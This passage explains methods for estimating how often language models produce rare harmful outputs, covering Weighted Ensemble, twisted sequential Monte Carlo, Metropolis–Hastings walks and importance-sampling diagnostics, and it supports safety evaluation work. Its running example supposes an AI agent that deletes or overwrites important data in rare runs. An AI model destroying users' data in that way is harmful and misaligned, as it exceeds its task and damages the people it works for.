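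Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when its weighted outputs are reused to estimate the probability of a different event. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. When they reused the old outputs, the steered copy and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates about 60% too low, while Weighted Ensemble with activations was within about 2% of the reference. The other two methods had sampled mostly highly toxic stories and few of the milder ones that now counted. Weighted Ensemble remains unbiased for any new event, but it may be less accurate than naive sampling if the event is unrelated to the groups.

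### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced the twisted method for language models in 2024. Like Weighted Ensemble, it extends many prefixes in parallel and copies the promising ones. It also changes how it draws the next token, using a "twist" function ψ that gives each prefix a value.

The ideal twist is the probability that the prefix will end in the event. The proposal for the next token is then

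q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix).

Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" otherwise, and that the event follows "Sure" 8% of the time and "Sorry" 0.02% of the time. The event probability is 0.0008 + 0.0002, or about 0.001. The ideal proposal opens with "Sure" 80% of the time, because that opening accounts for 80% of the event's probability.

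The ratio p/q at each token is ψ(prefix)/ψ(prefix + token). Multiplying these ratios along a whole output cancels every value of ψ except the first and last. The first is μ, since nothing has been written yet, and the last is 1, since the event has happened. Every output therefore has weight μ, as with any ideal proposal.

The ideal twist function isn't known in advance, so the method has to learn an approximation. Yang and colleagues point out that rare events provide very few examples to learn from. At μ = 10^-7, ten million ordinary outputs would contain about one example, which shows only a single path to the event. Zhao and colleagues train their twist functions with contrastive learning, which for a yes-or-no event also requires outputs that show the event. A graded score, if one exists, can provide an easier training signal.

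Yang and colleagues left the learned version out of their comparison for this reason and tried a variant without learning. For each prefix, it sampled 20 two-token continuations and averaged the target word's probability along them. It then copied the prefixes with the highest averages. On ten events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-6, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying had concentrated the sample on a few high-scoring prefixes. This shows that a plausible score isn't enough to improve on naive sampling, but the experiment didn't test learned twists.

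### A random walk over whole outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged but works with complete outputs. It runs a Metropolis–Hastings walk whose target is the original distribution tilted by exp(θs(x)), where s(x) is a score for the whole output and θ is the strength of the bias. Each step cuts the current output at a random position and has the original model write a new ending.

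For outputs of fixed length, the walk accepts the new output x′ with probability min{1, exp(θ[s(x′) − s(x)])}. The model's probabilities cancel because the model generated the new ending. At θ = 1, the walk always accepts an output with a higher score and accepts one that scores 2 points lower 14% of the time.

One walk can't give the event probability, since its normalizing constant is unknown. Dorman and colleagues therefore run walks at several strengths, add some naive outputs, and combine them all with a method from computational chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. The weight of an output in the combined sample is

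w(x) = 1 / Σ α_k exp(θ_k s(x))/Z_k,

where α_k is the share of outputs from strength θ_k and Z_k is that walk's constant. The constants have to be consistent with the weighted sample they produce, which gives one equation for each constant.

Overlap between the walks makes this possible. Suppose 1% of naive outputs score around 6. A biased walk visits scores of both 6 and 9, and after correcting for the bias, scores around 9 are 1,000 times less common than scores around 6. The probability of a score around 9 is then 1% × 1/1,000, or 10^-5, even if no naive output scored that high. If no walk covers the range between two groups of outputs, the walks can't determine the groups' relative probability.

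### How often a story model is hard to read

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story model, with one prompt about a rhinoceros and 100-token continuations. The score was the automated readability index, which estimates the age needed to understand a text:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A value of 1 corresponds to a child aged five to six, and 14 to a university student. A high value is a kind of failure for a model trained on children's stories.

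The walks used ten strengths in each direction and produced about 8 million outputs. Because each step rewrites only half an output on average, this took about as many tokens as the 4.2 million naive outputs used for comparison. The recombined walks filled in the large part of the tail where there were no naive outputs. They gave estimates for probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could reach, with much narrower relative confidence intervals.

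These tail estimates have no independent check. Dorman and colleagues recomputed them using only the first half of each walk, and some changed by nearly as much as their original value. The researchers conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. The confidence intervals come from resampling the walks, so they don't account for any region that all the walks missed.

Many of the outputs were extreme because of repetition more than difficult language. One gave a character a name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the index counts as one very long word. The finding is still real, because the model gave such text a fairly high probability.

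### The dispute over very rare events

Yang and colleagues applied the walk to events with verified probabilities. In each event, a given token appears in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. They used 128,000 outputs per event, which by their count took 1.38 times the computation of their own method, Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Target token | Reference probability | Rare Event Analysis | Iterative Unalignment |
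|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-4 |
| atten | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 7.5 × 10^-6 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-6 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^-8 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |

The walk never produced any of the three rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues warn that walks can pass the usual convergence check, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, without ever reaching the rare event. The statistic compares variation between walks with variation within each walk, so it can't detect an event that they all miss.

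Yang and colleagues blame the walk's local moves, but the settings may also have contributed. The score was the target token's log-probability averaged over the ten positions. If the token's probability at one position rises from one in 10 million to one in 1,000, the average rises by only 0.92. At θ = 1, the strongest bias used, the walk therefore visits such outputs just 2.5 times as often. They used the same bias strengths for every event without tuning them. With a stronger bias, the walk might have found some hits, though it would also have rejected more moves.

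The result also doesn't show that the readability estimates are wrong. Readability changes gradually as the text changes, whereas a token is either present or absent. Dorman and colleagues say that a yes-or-no event needs a smoothly varying substitute score that correlates well with it.

### What each method needs

| Method | What guides the search | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Groups of prefixes, based on activations or a score for unfinished text | Ability to continue a prefix, plus activations for the best version |
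| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | A value for every prefix, learned from examples of the event or a graded score | Token probabilities |
| Rare Event Analysis | A graded score for whole outputs | Ability to continue a prefix |

Weighted Ensemble has the weakest requirements for its guide, because the groups only have to separate prefixes with different chances of leading to the rare output. Rare Event Analysis and the version of Weighted Ensemble that uses only a score can both work through a commercial interface if users can supply the start of the model's reply.

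All three methods have more trouble estimating how often an agent deletes important data, because the judge may give only a yes or no at the end. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo then has almost no examples to learn from, and the random walk has no gradual increase in score to follow. Weighted Ensemble can still group prefixes by their activations, but it has no useful judge's score to switch to later.

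## When the variance makes an estimate untrustworthy

Suppose an agent deletes important data in one run in a million. In half of those runs it uses a delete command, and in the other half it overwrites the files, so each route has a probability of 5 × 10^-7. A proposal uses the delete command in half its runs but overwrites the files in only one run in 100 million. Suppose that within each route, the proposal produces outputs in the same proportions as the original model. Every delete run then has an importance weight of 5 × 10^-7 / 0.5 = 10^-6, and every overwrite run has a weight of 5 × 10^-7 / 10^-8 = 50.

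A sample of 10,000 runs will contain about 5,000 delete runs, which give an estimate of 5 × 10^-7 with a reported error of 1%. The chance that the sample also contains an overwrite run is only one in 10,000. Without one, the estimate is half the true value, and the reported error does not reflect this. With a single overwrite run, the estimate rises to 0.005, which is 5,000 times too high. The average over all samples is exactly one in a million, so the estimator is unbiased.

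The variance of one draw is almost exactly the average squared weight, counting misses as zero:

E[C(x) w(x)²] = 0.5 × (10^-6)² + 10^-8 × 50² ≈ 2.5 × 10^-5.

Naive sampling has a variance of 10^-6 per draw. This proposal's variance is 25 times as high, even though half its draws hit the event. For 10,000 draws, the true relative error is 5,000%, not 1%. Almost all the variance comes from overwrite runs, but nearly every sample contains none of these runs.

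Drawing a tenth of the sample from the original model would cap every weight at 10 and cut the variance to about four times that of naive sampling. But 99.94% of samples would still contain no overwrite run and would produce an estimate of half the true value.

### Diagnostics calculated from the same draws

The 5,000 delete runs have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 5,000, the maximum possible. In the long run, though, each hit from this proposal counts for only 1/(1 + χ²) of an equally weighted draw, or about one part in 12.5 million. The effective sample size and the sample variance are both wrong because they are calculated only from the weights in the sample, which don't include the weight of 50.

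Another common check, whether the weights of all the draws (hits and misses) average 1, doesn't help either, because overwrite runs contribute only 5 × 10^-7 to that average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it is unsound to stop sampling once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. For any small tolerance, there is a sample size by which this rule will probably have stopped the sampling, however badly the proposal fits. This is a proof of principle, since the guaranteed size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1.

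They also show the problem at realistic sample sizes. Their proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and their target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the average weight, which is exactly 1. The estimated error stayed fairly small up to a million draws and misrepresented the actual error. Nearly two thirds of samples of 1,000 draws contain no count above 66, although such counts make up 78% of the target's probability.

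Yang and colleagues found the same fault in a small artificial example, where most batches gave χ² estimates that were far too low. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal to the original, both restricted to the event, was easier to estimate, but it can be small even when under-coverage is severe. In the data-deletion example, it is about 0.69 and would hardly change if the proposal never overwrote files.

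### Longer outputs have more uneven weights

The weight of an output is a product of ratios, one per token, so its logarithm is a sum. Suppose that among the hits, each token independently adds an amount with standard deviation s. Over L tokens, the log-weight is then roughly normal with variance Ls², and

effective fraction = (average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−Ls²).

Any constant factor that all the hits share cancels. The table shows how much of a sample of hits remains effective.

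| Tokens | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 200 | 61% | 13.5% | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 2 in a billion | 2 × 10^-35 |

An s of 0.1 is a small discrepancy, since a token's ratio then typically varies by about 10%. Doubling s has the same effect as making the output four times as long. This is why letting the altered copy write only the opening helps so much. With s = 0.2, if the altered copy writes only the first ten tokens of a 200-token output, the effective fraction is 67%.

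The effective fraction calculated from a sample is usually too high. For 200 tokens with s = 0.2, 10,000 hits are equivalent to about three equally weighted draws, but the effective sample size calculated from a typical sample would be around 50, because the weights that contribute most to the average squared weight occur only about once in 100 million hits. Real tokens also aren't independent, and if the altered copy tends to err in the same direction throughout an output, the weights spread faster than this formula predicts.

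### How many draws are enough

One answer comes from the variance. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of 1 + χ², the reciprocal of the effective fraction. Chatterjee and Diaconis object that the variance often demands far more draws than good performance requires, because it includes extremely high estimates that almost never happen. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For a rare event, let

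D = E[log(p(x | event)/q(x))], with x drawn from p(x | event).

Their result is that roughly exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided the logarithm doesn't vary much around its average. More exactly, with n = exp(D + t) draws,

E|μ-hat/μ − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr[log(p(x | event)/q(x)) > D + t/2],

where the probability is again over x from p(x | event). A matching bound shows that with exp(D − t) draws, the estimate will probably be too low.

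For the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, the proposal centred at 5 has a D of about 1.6, so exp(D) is about 5. Naive sampling has exp(D) = 1/μ, or 3.5 million. These figures give only the scale of the sample needed, since Chatterjee and Diaconis didn't try to make their error bounds tight.

For the 200-token outputs with s = 0.2, the same calculation gives about 55 hits, compared with about 3,000 from the variance. But the log-weight has a standard deviation of 2.8, and allowing for one standard deviation raises the first figure to more than 900. For 2,000 tokens, the two criteria differ by many orders of magnitude, but both require more than 10^17 hits.

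The proviso about variation matters in the data-deletion example, where p(x | event)/q(x) is 1 for delete runs and 50 million for overwrite runs. D is the average of the two logarithms, 8.9, and exp(D) is about 7,000. A sample of 10,000 therefore looks large enough, yet its estimate is nearly always half the true value. This is consistent with the theorem. The logarithm is always 8.9 away from its average, so the upper bound on the error is useless until t is about twice that distance.

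*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) covers a series of problems in which the event can become rarer and the sample larger. It shows that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, μ-hat/μ, converges to 1 if and only if p(x | event)/(n q(x)) converges to 0 for x drawn from p(x | event). In practice, n must be much larger than p(x | event)/q(x) for nearly all of the event, not just on average. For data deletion, this means hundreds of millions of draws. Naive sampling would need only several million, because p(x | event)/q(x) is then 1/μ everywhere in the event.

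This also exposes a weakness of the cross-entropy method, which chooses the proposal with the lowest D. For data deletion, the method would choose the faulty proposal, with a D of 8.9, over the original model, with a D of 13.8. Beh and colleagues prove that importance sampling converges whenever naive sampling does if the proposal's D is much smaller than the original model's, but a moderate reduction isn't enough.

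Calculating these quantities for a real event requires already knowing where its probability lies. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They tried this on Donald Knuth's problem of counting paths across a grid that never cross themselves. The average share was still above 0.2 with 1,000 draws and became small at around 10,000.

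They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of N points with equal probability, while the target puts about half its probability on a single point. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal and the largest share of the total weight is tiny. The data-deletion example has the same structure, and its largest share is one in 5,000, far below the threshold.

### The Pareto diagnostic

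Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, propose a more informative test of the largest weights. With S draws, it works as follows:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 10,000 draws, M is 300.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. This is a family of curves for the tails of distributions, with a shape parameter k that is larger for heavier tails.
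3. If the fitted value, k-hat, exceeds 0.7, treat the estimate as unreliable.

If k is positive, only the moments of the weights up to order 1/k are finite. The variance is therefore infinite when k is above 0.5, and the mean is also infinite when k is above 1. A negative k indicates that the weights have an upper limit, as *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) notes. Multiplying every weight by a constant doesn't change k, so the test also works when the normalizing constant is unknown.

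For values between 0.5 and 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues still got useful estimates by replacing the M largest weights with values from the fitted curve, which adds some bias but lowers the variance. Above 0.7, both the estimates and their reported errors were unreliable. A later version of the test is stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives its threshold for S draws as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.5 for 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200.

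The k-hat diagnostic suits long outputs. With 10,000 hits of 200 tokens, k-hat would be roughly 0.4 for s = 0.1 and 0.9 for s = 0.2, so it would flag the second case, where the effective fraction is only 0.03%. Log-normal weights have finite variance at any length, so k-hat describes the tail within the range of the sample, not its ultimate shape, and can change as the sample grows. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, it fell from 0.64 with 100 draws to −0.28 with many more.

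When the weights are exact, only the hits affect the estimate of a rare event's probability, so it makes more sense to fit the test's curve to their weights alone. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a version of the test specific to the quantity being averaged, h(x), which multiplies each weight by √(1 + h(x)²) if h can be zero. For a yes-or-no event, this multiplies the weights of hits by 1.41 and leaves those of misses unchanged. In the data-deletion example, the misses have weights of about 2 and the delete runs have weights of 10^-6, so the 300 largest weights would all belong to misses.

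Even the k-hat test wouldn't expose the missing route. Vehtari and colleagues designed it to use only the observed weights, and the delete runs all have the same weight. A high k-hat is a good reason to reject an estimate, but a low one shows only that the weights of the routes already in the sample don't have a heavy tail.

### What a sample without hits allows

If n draws from the proposal contain no hits, they put an upper bound on the proposal's hit rate, but not on μ unless the weights are limited. Drawing a share a of the complete outputs from the original model limits the weights. The upper bound on μ is then 3/(an), which is no better than the bound those ordinary outputs would give alone.

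The token-by-token mixing that Angell and colleagues use gives a much weaker guarantee. The weight of an output with L tokens can reach a^(−L), so the bound becomes 3/(a^L n). Keeping this bound within a factor of ten of the naive sampling bound for 200-token outputs would require a to be almost 0.99, and the altered copy would then choose only about two tokens per output. Even if the mixing is limited to the first ten tokens, with a = 1/2, the weights can still reach 1,024, and from 10,000 clean outputs we could conclude only that μ is below about 31%.

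A positive estimate from exact weights gives a lower bound on μ. The estimator is never negative and its mean is μ, so it can exceed 20μ at most 5% of the time, and μ is at least μ-hat/20 at 95% confidence. Repeating the whole estimate gives a tighter bound. Each run exceeds 2μ at most half the time, so the probability that five independent runs all do so is at most 1/32. Half the smallest of the five estimates is then a lower bound at about 97% confidence. For data deletion, this would normally give about 2.5 × 10^-7, which is a correct lower bound. No number of runs gives a similar upper bound, because a neglected route can always add more probability.

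### Errors that more samples don't remove

Everything so far concerns random error, which a large enough sample would eventually remove. The mean squared error of an estimate is

variance of one draw / n + bias².

Taking 100 times as many draws cuts the random error by a factor of ten but doesn't change the bias, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

The judge is an important source of bias. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs makes a true failure rate of one in a million look about 100 times higher. Missing failures biases the estimate much less. A judge that missed half of them but raised no false alarms would halve the estimate.

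Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate works only if the false-alarm rate is known very accurately. Estimating μ to within 10% would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within 0.1%, which takes about a million false alarms and hence 10 billion correctly labeled harmless outputs. Checking the flagged outputs by hand takes less work. Only about 1% of them are real failures, so checking 10,000 would find about 100 and give an error of about 10%. The fraction that are real failures is the precision that Wang and colleagues use in their correction. But collecting those 10,000 flagged outputs would still take 100 million ordinary runs.

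With importance sampling, false alarms can look like a variance problem. Suppose half the proposal's outputs are real failures and the rest are ordinary harmless outputs with a weight of 2. In 10,000 draws, the expected number of false alarms is only 0.5. About 61% of samples therefore contain none and give an estimate near 10^-6. In the other samples, every false alarm adds 2 × 10^-4. An analyst would see a stable estimate that occasionally jumps because of one draw with a very large weight. The analyst has to read the output to tell whether that draw is a real failure by a neglected route, as in the data-deletion example, or a mistake by the judge, as it is here.

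The estimate also depends on the cut-off for harm. Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 or 1 would define a different event with its own probability, so an estimate means little without a stated cut-off.

More samples also can't correct errors caused by a wrong input distribution, the independence assumption in QLD, or the fitted prior in GA-AMLS. Sampling settings can matter as much, so the original probabilities in the weights have to come from the model run with the settings people will use.

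### Checks to ask for

Anyone relying on a single estimate can ask for several independent repeats, which should redo the search or the training of the proposal and not only the final draws. Wide disagreement between the repeats would indicate uneven weights or a random walk that moves too slowly. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the repeats can all miss the same outputs. For example, 100 samples from the faulty data-deletion proposal have only a 1% chance of including even one overwrite run.

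The hits from each search are also worth comparing. In the earlier example, where a prompt triggers the event if three positions hold the same token, each search may settle on a different token. The estimates would all be about one in a billion, but the hits would show that each search had covered a different part of the event.

Trying a different kind of proposal helps, but the two estimates can agree and both be wrong. A proposal that overwrites files in half its runs and almost never uses the delete command would also give 5 × 10^-7. A better test is to take the hits from one proposal and calculate their weights under the other. The first overwrite run would have a weight of 50 under the original proposal, revealing that the original had missed this kind of hit. Drawing half the sample from each proposal, and using the average of their probabilities as q in the weights, gives every hit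 a weight of 2 × 10^-6. Ten thousand draws would then estimate the full probability of one in a million with an error of about 1%.

The method should also have been tested on events of known probability, such as those of Yang and colleagues, with the same settings and without retuning for each event. If it gets 30 out of 30 such events right, the rule for clean runs implies, at 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than about 10% of events of that kind. The test events should resemble the real one in rarity, output length and the number of different ways they can happen, because success on single words is weak evidence that the method will work on an event like data deletion.

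Finally, the estimate should agree with naive sampling wherever the event is common enough to count. If the estimate is 5 × 10^-7, 10 million ordinary runs should contain about five failures. The true rate of one in a million would produce about ten, which is hard to tell from five, but with 100 million runs it would be easy to tell 50 from 100. For rarer events, one can loosen the definition until naive sampling works, for example by lowering the judge's cut-off, and compare the two methods there. This comparison would catch mistakes in the weights and many faults in the proposal, but it would miss a route that contributes little to the probability of the looser event and most of the probability of the strict one.
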